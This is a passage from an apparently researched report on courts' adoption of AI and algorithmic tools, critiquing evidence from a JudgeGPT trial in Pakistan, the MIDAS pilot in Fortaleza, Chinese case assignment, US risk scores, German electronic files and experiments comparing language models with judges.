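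Spillovers could narrow the gap if trained judges passed drafts and advice to colleagues, who would then share the gain. Judges in the trial were not allowed to share accounts, and the control group's survey answers did not change with how heavily their district used JudgeGPT, but nobody tested whether untrained colleagues closed more cases. Another 492 judges, many of them in the same districts, got the tool in September 2024, and their work may account for roughly a quarter of the estimate.

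A bigger problem is the data. The share of trained judges in a district cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics give it an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The denominator is probably far too small in some districts, since some entries in the data list no sitting judges. The paper also gives the standard deviation of the share, the usual measure of spread, as 0.20 in the text but 4.9 in the table.

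The result is precise enough to suggest that the impossible values were included in the calculation. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, is only 600 on an estimate of 9,239. For a comparison with one year after the start and three before, it should be roughly σ√(4/3) / (s√118), where σ is the variation in a district's yearly count that the model leaves unexplained, about 17,000 cases, and s is the spread of the shares. A spread of 0.20 gives a standard error of about 9,000, as large as the estimate. A spread of 4.9 gives about 400. Real standard errors can differ from this simple formula, but a fifteenfold difference would be surprising. A few districts with impossible shares probably determined the estimate, and the 6.3 per cent extrapolates from them to ordinary districts.

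The district comparison is also only partly random, because a district's share depends on both the draw and how many of its judges volunteered. Energetic courts may have produced more volunteers, and the calculation adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies but not for the number of volunteers. Resolved cases also weren't among the primary outcomes in the plan that the researchers registered in advance. They added this measure once the records became available.

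Those records are erratic. By the researchers' count, Pakistan's district courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. The number of judges is very unlikely to have grown nearly that fast, so changes in recording or drives to close simple cases probably explain much of the rise. The rise in 2024 alone was about 14,000 cases per district, more than seven times the effect the researchers attribute to JudgeGPT. Their method removes such a rise only if it is the same in every district.

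Official sources disagree about the totals too. The Law and Justice Commission of Pakistan's *Judicial Statistics of Pakistan 2024*, the yearbook behind the trial's figures, reports that Punjab's district courts closed 4.35 million cases, about 80 per cent of the national total. Dawn's *LHC district judiciary disposed of 38m cases in 2024* (2025) gives the provincial high court's count as 36.57 million, which would be about 3.66 million if Dawn misplaced a decimal point. The yearbook also reports that Punjab's courts closed 372,000 more cases than they received, yet their backlog grew by 113,000. A note attributes such differences to transfers, reopened cases and physical recounts, so some "closed" cases were probably transferred or reopened.

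Mehmood and colleagues ran many checks, finding that districts with many and few trained judges looked similar before the trial and that the effect stayed positive whichever region they left out. Two other checks don't depend on the size of the faulty shares, but their estimated effects are too large to come from a chatbot. When the researchers split districts at the median share, the two halves differed by roughly 10,000 cases per district or more. For four trained judges, that would be 2,500 extra cases each, more than a typical judge resolves in a year. When they used the number of trained judges instead of the share, doubling that number was associated with about 15,000 more cases, half of an average district's output. The districts with more trained judges were evidently improving for other reasons as well.

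A real gain is still likely, since judges kept using the tool voluntarily. If each of the 212 prompts saved 20 minutes, a judge would save about 70 hours over 40 weeks, or 4 per cent of a 45-hour week. With 20 per cent of judges trained, a district would resolve about 0.8 per cent more cases, far too few to detect in these yearbooks.

### What later data could settle

The most direct test would compare how many cases individual judges closed in each of the three groups. It would require court records for each judge, but no assumptions about districts. It would also show whether JudgeGPT changes output without targeted training. The yearbooks can't show this because the group given JudgeGPT without that training started only in February 2025.

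The 2025 yearbook would help less, because a judge trained in one district may now close cases in another. ISSRA's analysis of the country's backlog, *The Endless Wait*, lists frequent transfers of judges among the main causes. The contrast between districts should still be stronger in the 2025 data, since all 1,197 judges in the targeted group had the tool by then, provided the researchers correct the shares and compare districts with similar numbers of volunteers.

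Other reforms will also make the effect of AI harder to isolate. The Federal Judicial Academy's *redifining access to justice* lists model courts for criminal and civil cases, mediation centres in every district of Punjab, and judges designated for commercial disputes. The province's courts decided 3.88 million cases in 2025, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Over 3.88m cases decided across Punjab courts in 2025*. That is about 6 per cent more than the high court's own count for 2024. As far as anyone can tell, the match with the trial's headline result is a coincidence, because the provincial figure has no comparison group and the high court credits case management and institutional reforms.

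### Sorting rulings in Fortaleza

The Brazilian pilot tested a much narrower tool. After a judge in Fortaleza issues a ruling, a clerk in a central office prepares the document needed to carry it out, such as a summons letter or an order to seize assets. The summons orders in ten debt cases differ only in names, addresses and amounts, but a clerk would normally open each case, identify the type of order, choose a template and fill it in.

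The state court of Ceará created MIDAS, which groups pending rulings with similar text, much as Athos groups appeals. The clerk analyses the group once and produces the letters for the whole group together. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) reports a test of MIDAS with 62 clerks between 30 June and 14 August 2025. Thirty-seven clerks used MIDAS, 22 of them for only part of their work, and the other 25 kept to the old procedure.

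Clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more files a day, a rise of 37 per cent. Pierri and colleagues estimate that the time per file fell from 16 minutes to 12, but they didn't time anyone. They assumed that clerks spent an entire eight-hour day on files and that the control group produced 30 a day. A 37 per cent rise implies that the control group produced closer to 26, which would mean the time fell from about 18 minutes to 13. Either way, the saving is far easier to believe than JudgeGPT's because it clearly comes from steps that clerks no longer repeat.

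A script randomly sent some of the rulings in each group to the control clerks, but the choice of which clerks got MIDAS was not random. If managers gave MIDAS to faster clerks, the result could look the same even if the tool had no effect. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences between clerks, but it assumes that these differences are unrelated to who got the tool. Comparing the clerks' output before the pilot would have tested that assumption.

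The random split of rulings didn't fully work either. Urgent rulings can't wait for a group to form, so the control clerks handled 5,799 of them and the MIDAS clerks 680. Among non-urgent rulings, 16 per cent of the MIDAS clerks' work came from final judgments, against 7 per cent for the control clerks. The gain held when the researchers adjusted for this mix, and it was still 8 to 9 files a day when they excluded clerks who had ever produced more than 100 in a day.

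Working in batches may also slow individual cases. In the MIDAS group, the median non-urgent ruling took 6 days to become a file, compared with 2 days in the control group. The cause is unclear, but rulings may have waited for similar ones to arrive. Clerks can therefore get through more files while some creditors wait longer for a letter. Pierri and colleagues also warn that faster clerks may only move the queue to the judges.

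They argue that a grouping error wastes time without affecting anyone's rights, because the clerk still decides what each ruling requires. This is mostly right, and it explains why a court could try MIDAS with so little risk. But the argument depends on the clerk noticing a ruling that doesn't belong in the group, since a summons starts legal deadlines. The pilot did not measure the quality of the files.

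### Who gets which case in China

Algorithms can also decide which judge hears a case. Chinese court managers used to assign cases themselves. This let them give hard cases to experienced judges, but it also let people with connections get a case sent to a friendly judge. From 2014 the Supreme People's Court pushed courts to automate assignment. Some provinces adopted random assignment, for example to whichever judge had the fewest cases, and others bought machine-learning systems that pick a judge using data on past cases.

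Zuo (2025), *Algorithm as Manager*, a draft marked preliminary, uses 66 million published case documents to compare random assignment with assignment by machine learning. Eight provinces switched to random assignment and 18 to machine learning, at different times up to 2020. Zuo compares courts that had already switched with courts that switched to the same kind of system later.

Random assignment slightly reduced both court performance and judges' effort. An index of court performance, built from cases processed, appeals and reversals, fell by 0.054 standard deviations, mostly because appeals increased. An index of judges' effort fell by 0.114, as rulings became about 47 characters shorter and cited slightly fewer legal provisions. Machine learning produced no significant change in either index.

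Zuo's explanation is that human managers were slightly more likely to give complicated cases to experienced judges. Random assignment removed this tendency, while machine learning kept it in weaker form, probably because the software learned from the managers' past choices. This explanation fits the results, although the tendency was small even under human managers.

The provinces chose their systems, partly according to which suppliers were nearby, so this is weaker evidence than a random draw would give. Zuo also dates each switch from the start of the supplier's contract, which shows that a system was available but not that courts used it. A court that ignored its new software would also show no change. Most importantly, the indices don't measure whether the reform achieved its purpose, which was to stop people from choosing their judge. Slightly more appeals might be acceptable if it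 did, and machine learning that copies managers' habits might copy their favouritism too.

### Drawing lots by case

JudgeGPT's trial randomised judges, but courts can also randomise cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff number criminal cases in order of arrival. For a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, they gave the judge a printout at the bail hearing only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, a recommendation and the defendant's record, and the judge could ignore all of it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the procedure, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count it as the first randomised field trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

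This design avoids the problem in Fortaleza because the same judge decides cases with and without the recommendations, so a quick or lenient judge affects both groups equally. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions on cash bail.

Assigning cases also has a weakness, since a judge who learns from the printouts may apply the lesson to the odd-numbered cases too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that judges' responses depend on the experiment, including how many of their cases come with a prediction and how much they trust it. A judge who sees a score in half of all cases may treat it differently from one who sees it every time. The paper recommends randomising at two levels. In Pakistan, that could have meant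 randomly choosing what share of judges to train in each district, as well as which judges. This would have made the district comparison a real experiment and measured spillovers.

Researchers have since run a second trial of the same score in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone.

### Checkable tasks and training

The gains in these studies are clearest where a person can check the software's work at a glance. A clerk in Fortaleza can see that a divorce order doesn't belong among debt summonses, and MIDAS has the most believable gain of the three tools. The editing and summaries that training encouraged in Pakistan are also easy to check. Nobody can check case assignments this way, because a poor match between judge and case only shows up much later, if at all. Machine learning assigned cases no better than the managers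 it replaced.

The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because the three studies differ in country, staff and method, and none of them compared a checkable task with an uncheckable one using the same tool. Mehmood and colleagues show that training changed what judges asked for, but not that the new requests led to more resolved cases.

The evidence on training is stronger, although it comes from one trial that measured use rather than results. Judges who got JudgeGPT without training hardly used it, so a court that only hands out accounts should expect little use. MIDAS seems to need less training because it changes the order in which work reaches clerks and doesn't require them to write prompts.

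Ceará's court now plans a statewide randomised trial that adds a tool to help judges draft decisions. Drafts are harder to check than groups of similar rulings. The researchers hope to learn whether faster work by clerks shortens the backlog or only leaves more cases waiting for judges.

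## The long record: risk scores and electronic files in courts

The trials in Pakistan and Fortaleza were too short to show whether courts keep using a tool once the novelty wears off. Risk scores and electronic files are older technologies with a longer record. Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since 1997, and Germany has let its courts keep electronic files since 2005. Judges can ignore a risk score, and many do. Once the paper files are gone, judges have to use the electronic ones, but a court system can take twenty years to make that change.

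### From points to a recommendation

Most American risk scores are weighted checklists. Their developers search old court and police records for facts that tend to go with later arrests or missed hearings, give each fact a number of points, and add up the points to get a score. Such scores can predict about as well as far more complicated software, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). They cite a study of missed hearings in which predictions based on two facts, a defendant's age and past missed hearings, were nearly as good as those of machine-learning models that used 64 facts.

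The Public Safety Assessment, the score that Dane County tested, uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. Suppose the police arrest someone who already has a charge pending, has one old conviction and missed two hearings last year. The assessment calculates this person's risk of missing court as follows.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
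| A previous conviction | 1 |
| Two or more missed hearings in the past two years | 4 |
| No missed hearings before that | 0 |
| Total | 6 |

The conversion table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) turns 6 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The assessment scores the risk of a new arrest separately, by adding up points for seven facts.

Each county sets its own rules for turning the two scores into advice about the defendant. These rules reflect local law, budgets and tolerance for risk, so the same scores can lead to different advice in different counties. In an example from Fresno County, California, when a defendant scores 5 for missing court and 6 for a new arrest, the advice is release with support from pretrial services. For scores of 1 and 2, it is release on a promise to return.

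### Effects that faded

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, studied what judges did next. The Intercept (2020) reports that in the first months the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, with the largest increase among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

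The score was still mandatory in 2016, so a list of court technology would have shown full adoption from 2011 onwards. The mandate ensured that judges received a score, but it could not make them rely on it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which compares Kentucky with Virginia, found tremendous variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations, and little or no effect on incarceration in either state.

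Kentucky's rise was measured by comparing bail decisions before and after a statewide reform, so other changes at the time may have contributed to it. Travis County, Texas, offers a cleaner test because it introduced its score overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants before and after the change. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. The comparison is most reliable close to the date of the change, so the initial effects are better established than how quickly they faded.

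Judges in New York City also depart from their risk score's recommendations. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a Data Collaborative for Justice report covering 251,917 court appearances, found that the score recommended release on a simple promise to return in 88 per cent of cases between 2021 and 2023. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, summarises the collaborative's findings as showing that the city's judges do not follow the recommendations and are not consistent across races.

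### Virginia after two decades

Virginia's legislature wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders. In 1994 it asked a new sentencing commission to find the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison, so that judges could give them an alternative punishment. The commission built a risk score, tried it in a few places from 1997 and introduced it statewide in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is low enough, they tick a box on the cover page that recommends an alternative punishment.

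Stevenson and Doleac found that judges followed this recommendation in 44 per cent of cases, but the box still influenced their sentencing. Defendants whose total fell just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than otherwise almost identical defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The overall incarceration rate did not fall, however, because judges became harsher towards defendants whose box was not ticked. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

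Many of the judges' departures from the score favored young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's total, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they continued to do so. If they had always followed the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. These judges may have understood the prediction but disagreed about what a sentence is for, in which case a more accurate score would not have persuaded them.

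A separate score for sex offenders had an unintended effect. Sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after its introduction, even though it could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, a motive several judges mentioned in interviews. This is a guess, but it fits the result better than the idea that judges learned something new about the risk, since the score only ranks offenders against one another.

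Both scores are still in use. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers 4,225 drug, fraud and larceny cases with a completed worksheet. The score recommended an alternative in 49 per cent of them, and judges gave one to 49.3 per cent of those defendants. In about a third of these cases the alternative was a jail term in place of a longer prison sentence. The state has replaced its original checklist with two newer ones, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 44 per cent, but after more than twenty years judges still turn down about half of the recommendations.

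The same report gives a much higher figure for agreement with the sentencing guidelines, 88 per cent of these cases. But the commission counts a judge as agreeing whether they choose the recommended alternative or the ordinary prison term, so the figure is an accurate measure of compliance with the guidelines and almost useless for assessing how much judges relied on the score.

### Agreement without influence in Dane County

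Even the 49.3 per cent overstates the score's influence, because a judge might have chosen an alternative even without a recommendation. The trial in Dane County can separate agreement from influence, because court commissioners, who decide bail there, saw the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the decisions in 1,891 of the trial's cases. The table below also uses the recommendations that commissioners were not shown.

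| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| It was cash bail, and the commissioner released without cash | 57% | 48% |
| It was release without cash, and the commissioner set cash bail | 15% | 11% |

Showing commissioners the recommendation raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5 per cent. A court that published only the 75.5 per cent would appear to rely heavily on the score, even though most of that agreement would have occurred without it. Commissioners also departed from harsher recommendations far more often than from milder ones, whether or not they had seen them.

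In January 2024, Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent were released without cash when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. Police rearrested 28 per cent of defendants in the group with the score before their cases ended, and 27 per cent in the group without it, a difference well within chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the groups either.

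The researchers offer two likely reasons. Defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones, so the score gave commissioners little information. The kind of bail may also have made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the kind they got, in which case even a perfect score could hardly have helped.

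The trial did show one possible benefit. In an interim analysis of 2,262 arrests, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less between cases when commissioners had the printout. Defendants may value that consistency regardless of its effect on crime rates.

On 3 January 2020, before any of these results and four years before the final report, Dane County began printing the score for every eligible defendant in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The county kept using the score after the disappointing findings. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes it as part of bail decisions. The results may not apply to every court. According to *Triage Score*,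 judges in the four Utah counties that tested the same score make the first bail decision from files alone, without a hearing. A judge who never sees the defendant might rely on the score more.

### A court's limit and a referendum's

In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, before sentencing him. Loomis had argued that a defendant can't challenge a score when the company keeps its formula secret. The court held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine the sentence. It also required written warnings with each COMPAS report, including that the formula is secret and that studies had raised questions about how the tool rates minority defendants.

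This version of the human-decides rule predates ChatGPT by several years and is just as hard to check, because a judge can comply by stating that other factors would have led to the same sentence. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that courts have done little to restrict such tools. In 2019 they counted 28 states that used risk scores in sentencing and at least 7 more where some counties did.

California's voters went further than Wisconsin's judges. In November 2020 about 56 per cent voted against a 2018 state law that would have abolished cash bail and based release before trial largely on risk scores. Bail companies, which stood to lose their business, had suspended the law by collecting enough signatures to force a referendum. Some civil rights groups that disliked cash bail also opposed the law because they feared biased scores, so the result reflects both support for bail and distrust of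 algorithms. The requirement to use scores never took effect, but counties could still use them alongside cash bail.

### Twenty years to replace paper

An electronic file doesn't advise a judge on anything, so it raises few of these objections, but Germany has still found it hard to introduce. It first allowed electronic court files in 2005, and a 2017 law required all courts to use them by 1 January 2026. Pilot projects began in 2016, according to the German news site heise. A law dated 8 December 2025, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung der Vorschriften über die Einführung der elektronischen Akte* (2025), lets the federal government and the 16 states, which run most courts, postpone the change until 1 January 2027.

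The union ver.di (2025), which represents court staff, supported the delay and also complained of pressure and poor or missing training. It said digital files had not yet sped up cases across the board. Lawyers, who have had to file electronically since 2022, were less sympathetic. Their national association, DAV, called for uniform systems throughout the country that courts would have to use and train staff on.

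Germany's division of responsibility also makes the delay harder to manage. A Bundestag paper warned that a court receiving a paper file from another state would have to check whether that state had been allowed to create it on paper. It also predicted that some states would miss the deadline for their opt-out rules, leaving courts to keep files in the wrong form for weeks or months. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, was still changing its start dates in December 2025, according to its law gazette, GV. NRW. (2025).

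Brazil started at nearly the same time as Germany but took about 15 years, compared with at least 22 in Germany. Its law on electronic cases dates from 2006, and from March 2022 the CNJ barred courts other than the Supreme Court from accepting new cases on paper. The main difference is probably that the CNJ can bind nearly every court in the country, while Germany needs the cooperation of 16 justice ministries. Uniform software doesn't seem to be essential, since Brazilian courts run several different case systems. Brazil's enormous backlog also gave its courts a stronger reason to hurry, and we can't tell from two countries which cause mattered more.

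### Why paper holds AI back

Software can't analyse a contract that exists only on paper. According to Werner (2025), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Vorschriften über die Einführung*, written for the German judges' association, the German reform makes it easier to switch between paper and electronic form within one case. For example, if a builder's invoice and the customer's reply are electronic but the contract is on paper, a language model could produce a fluent summary of the dispute that omits the contract's clause on defects.

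Scanning helps, and today's models read scans much better than the software VICTOR first relied on, but someone still has to scan the pages and put them in the right file. Old cases matter as well as new ones, because classifiers learn from them and retrieval-augmented chatbots search them.

Paper is much less of an obstacle to personal use. Padilla needed no electronic file to type four short questions into ChatGPT, and a judge can photograph a page with a phone. Paper files therefore cause more delay for tools that a court can supervise than for tools it can't. Risk scores don't depend on electronic court files either, because an official can copy the facts from a criminal record onto a worksheet. This probably helps explain why American courts adopted the scores so early.

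### How far the record applies to drafting assistants

Risk scores gave judges one more thing to consider and sometimes put pressure on them to change their minds. Judges lost nothing by ignoring the score, and the worksheet saved them no time. A drafting assistant does some of the judge's work, so a judge who gives it up has to write that text again. Judges in Pakistan sent JudgeGPT more and more prompts over 40 weeks, whereas the effect of Texas's score had disappeared after two months. The fading influence of risk scores is therefore weak evidence that judges will tire of chatbots. It is better evidence about software that recommends an outcome, such as China's sentencing tools, although American judges don't work under the supervision that Chinese judges do.

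Judges' frequent departures from risk scores may also make them look more independent than they would be with an AI assistant. A judge in Virginia can read the criminal record and form a view of the defendant before checking whether the ticked recommendation fits. That is harder when a language model has summarised the record first. Researchers can count rejected recommendations because the recommendation and the sentence are both on file, but a summary gives them nothing comparable to count.

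## What sets the pace and depth of adoption

Brazil and India each have tens of millions of unresolved cases. Brazil's courts have 92 AI projects in regular use, while in 2025 India's government still described SUPACE, the Supreme Court's tool for preparing cases, as experimental. A large backlog is not enough to make courts adopt AI. Adoption may also depend on digitised files, training, judges' private access to chatbots, who answers for errors, how easily users can check the output, and whether a central body can order or pay for tools.

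### Eight jurisdictions and seven possible causes

| | Caseload | Central body | Court files | Training in AI | Checking the main tools | Who answers for errors | Private use of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37.5 million new cases in 2025 | Sets targets, but local courts built most tools | Electronic, on separate systems | Unclear | Easy for file indexes, hard for drafted reasons | The judge, under close supervision | Yes, extent unknown |
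| Brazil | 82.7 million pending in 2024 | Binds nearly every court | Electronic for new cases since 2022 | Patchy | Easy for sorting, harder for summaries | The judge | Common, often on personal accounts |
| Colombia | 5,000 tutelas a day reach one court | Sets national guidelines | Unclear | 50-hour course for volunteers | Hard, since most users have general chatbots | The judge | Common, mostly free versions |
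| India | About 40 million pending in lower courts | High courts make rules state by state | Unclear | Unclear | Easy for translations | The judge, with discipline in Kerala | Known from rulings |
| Pakistan | 1.9 million pending in trial courts | Academy trains judges | Few lower-court rulings digitised | Course for 1,197 judges | Easy for edits, hard for legal answers | The judge | Common among course volunteers |
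| Estonia | Small | Ministry supplies software | Electronic, on one portal | Unclear | Easy for transcripts and redaction | The judge | Unknown |
| US federal courts | Growing | Issues guidance, but districts set policy | Electronic | Most surveyed judges knew of none | Moderate, with links to sources | The judge, in public | Common outside work |
| Germany | Unclear | 16 states run most courts | Partly paper | Poor or missing, according to the staff union | Unclear | The judge | Unclear |

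Eight jurisdictions are too few to separate the effects of seven causes. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, so several explanations will always fit the same eight cases. The measures of adoption also differ, since Shenzhen counts cases, Brazil counts projects and American researchers count judges. Courts that have done nothing with AI attract few studies, so they are missing from the comparison. A counterexample can show that a cause is not sufficient or not necessary, but a country that fits an explanation is only weak evidence for it. Training is the only cause that has been tested in a randomised trial.

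Court backlogs are consistent with AI adoption in Brazil and China. In *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) explain that lawsuits in China multiplied while a reform reduced the number of people allowed to judge them. But backlogs don't explain the pace of adoption in India, whose lower courts had 40 million pending cases according to a figure that Ferrari and colleagues cite, or in Estonia, which automated debt claims despite a tiny caseload. A backlog probably gives courts a reason to adopt AI but not the means. Chen and Li also mention another motive, China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and note that it accounted for more than half of the 933 legal technology patents registered in 2018.

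A strong central body may also speed adoption. Brazil's CNJ could end paper filing by order, while Germany, which has no such body, has been slow to move to electronic files. Ferrari and colleagues, who compared Brazil, China and the United States, attribute the scarcity of purpose-built AI in American courts partly to the courts' decentralised government. But most projects that Brazilian courts developed in 2024 didn't use Sinapses, even though the CNJ had made it the national AI platform, and American judges took up AI without being ordered to.

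Digitised files and AI adoption don't always go together. They do in Estonia, whose payment orders depend on claims that creditors enter through a national portal. But the American federal courts have built few AI systems, even though their records are so thoroughly electronic that Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, could match 46 million entries in court logs to individual cases. In Pakistan, judges used a chatbot although most lower-court rulings aren't digitised.

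In Pakistan, judges who took a course on JudgeGPT used it far more than those who got only an account, which suggests that training increases use. But most federal judges in the Northwestern survey had used AI, even though most knew of no AI training available to them.

Ease of checking could explain why the clerks in Fortaleza use AI, since they can see at a glance whether an order belongs in a batch. It doesn't explain its use by Pakistan's judges, who mostly asked general legal questions, whose answers are the hardest to check. For many judges, convenience seems to outweigh the difficulty of checking.

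Judges answer for errors in every country in the table, so this responsibility can't explain why the countries differ. It may explain why none is known to let software decide contested cases alone. But it doesn't stop judges from relying heavily on software in private, as some of the JudgeGPT conversations show.

Private access to chatbots seems to explain only part of how quickly judges adopt AI. It fits Colombia and India, where judges quoted ChatGPT in rulings before their institutions had rules on it. But American federal judges all have access too, and many of those surveyed had never used AI at work.

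### Is AI's ability the limit?

A simpler explanation for courts' shallow use of AI would be that it can't decide cases well enough. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran tested this by giving language models cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments.

The newer of their studies, *Silicon Formalism*, concerns a passenger badly hurt in a car driven by a friend. The passenger's damages came to $750,000. Kansas law capped them at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In half of the versions the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* treats this as the state where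 both people lived.

GPT-5 followed the law, as the designers defined it, in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The judges' figure slightly exaggerates the gap because more of them happened to get versions in which few followed the law. Weighting the eight versions equally raises it to 61 per cent. With the same weighting, judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77 per cent of the time and South Dakota's vaguer standard about 45 per cent.

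Much of the difference seems to come from judges' dislike of the cap. The law required 46 per cent of them to apply it, but only 31 per cent did. Posner and Saran doubt that all these decisions were mistakes, since South Dakota's standard arguably lets a judge give weight to other connections. Kansas's supreme court struck down the real cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part.

The 52 per cent is also not an error rate for real courts, because the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs of one model are more like asking one person 200 times than polling 200 judges. The study is still good evidence that a 2025 model could very reliably apply a legal rule to settled facts and written arguments.

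Older models did worse. GPT-4o followed the law in 90 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1 did so in only 50 per cent, because it chose the law of the parties' home state wherever the court sat. Courts often use older models, so their AI can be much weaker than the best available. In Pakistan, for example, JudgeGPT runs on the GPT-4 family.

Weak tools held back the use of AI in the past. In *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, a 2021–22 interview in Judicature International, Benjamin Chen said judges had found the results of similar-case searches "not close enough to actually be helpful". Chen, who wrote the 2020 study with Zhiyu Li, thought the success of AI in Chinese courts was "a little overblown".

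The remaining difference between models and judges may be less about ability than about what people want from a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal as human judges had, swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. They told the model that real judges respond to sympathy, and told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and sometimes should depart from the rules to reach a just result. Neither instruction worked. But GPT-4o's written reasons always matched its decisions, while 3 of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result.

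Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. AI's limited ability probably no longer prevents this, but it may still do so when witnesses contradict each other, a situation neither experiment tested.

### Would the public accept a machine's decision?

Posner and Saran also doubt that voters would tolerate machine judges whose selection they couldn't influence. The public opinion studies mostly support this view, though few asked people about a case of their own.

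Chen and Li surveyed about 1,000 Chinese internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. Most of the legal-aid seekers said they would believe a human over a machine if the two disagreed. A minority would believe the machine because they thought it was more impartial. These interviews predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

A machine can affect the outcome of a dispute even if people trust judges more. Terminals in Chinese court lobbies estimate a visitor's chance of winning and list the money and time a lawsuit would take and the harm it would do to relationships. According to Judicature International, this helps steer people towards mediation. Someone who would believe a judge over a machine may therefore settle before seeing a judge. How often this happens is unclear, because the researchers found it hard to approach people using the terminals and relied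 on local newspaper interviews for users' reactions.

American evidence is also mixed. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the 1,800 participants in a 2025 experiment generally preferred judges who relied on their own expertise. Ferrari and colleagues cite the same experiment's finding that Black participants rated judges who used AI higher for legitimacy and fair procedure than White and Hispanic participants did. This may be because groups that have experienced biased courts see AI as a check on bias.

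Zhang and Xu's figures need to be read with care because some are inconsistent. They report that 70 per cent of the public supports AI in auxiliary roles and that only 2 per cent highly trust it with key decisions, which is plausible. But they also give trust in AI-assisted judging as 35 per cent, and they label the same figure in their table as trust in the judicial system. They put the share of American judges unsure about using AI at 68 per cent in one place and 58 per cent in another.

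Public opinion does not seem to have set the pace of adoption so far. China's courts adopted AI although most of the legal-aid seekers in Chen and Li's study preferred human judgment. Few people know when a judge has used a chatbot. California's 2020 referendum on risk scores is the clearest case of voters stopping a tool, but bail companies had forced that vote. Opinion probably matters more for how deeply courts adopt AI, because a government that openly let software decide contested cases would have to defend that choice.

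### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

The volume of new lawsuits also pushes courts to adopt AI. Brazil's courts receive about 39 million a year, more than China's, although China has more than six times as many people. Low fees were bringing large numbers of lawsuits to Brazil's courts long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main reason there are so many.

AI's effect should be easier to find in the American federal courts, because the share of civil cases in which someone appears without a lawyer had stayed near 11 per cent for about two decades. Shah and Levy's figures, which exclude prisoners' cases, cover the period that followed.

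| | Earlier average | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a self-represented party | 23,210 a year | 41,490 |
| Their share of civil cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases with only the plaintiff self-represented | 19,705 a year | 39,167 |
| Cases with only the defendant self-represented | 4,650 a year | 3,896 |
| Log entries per self-represented case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |

The rise is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work. It is almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

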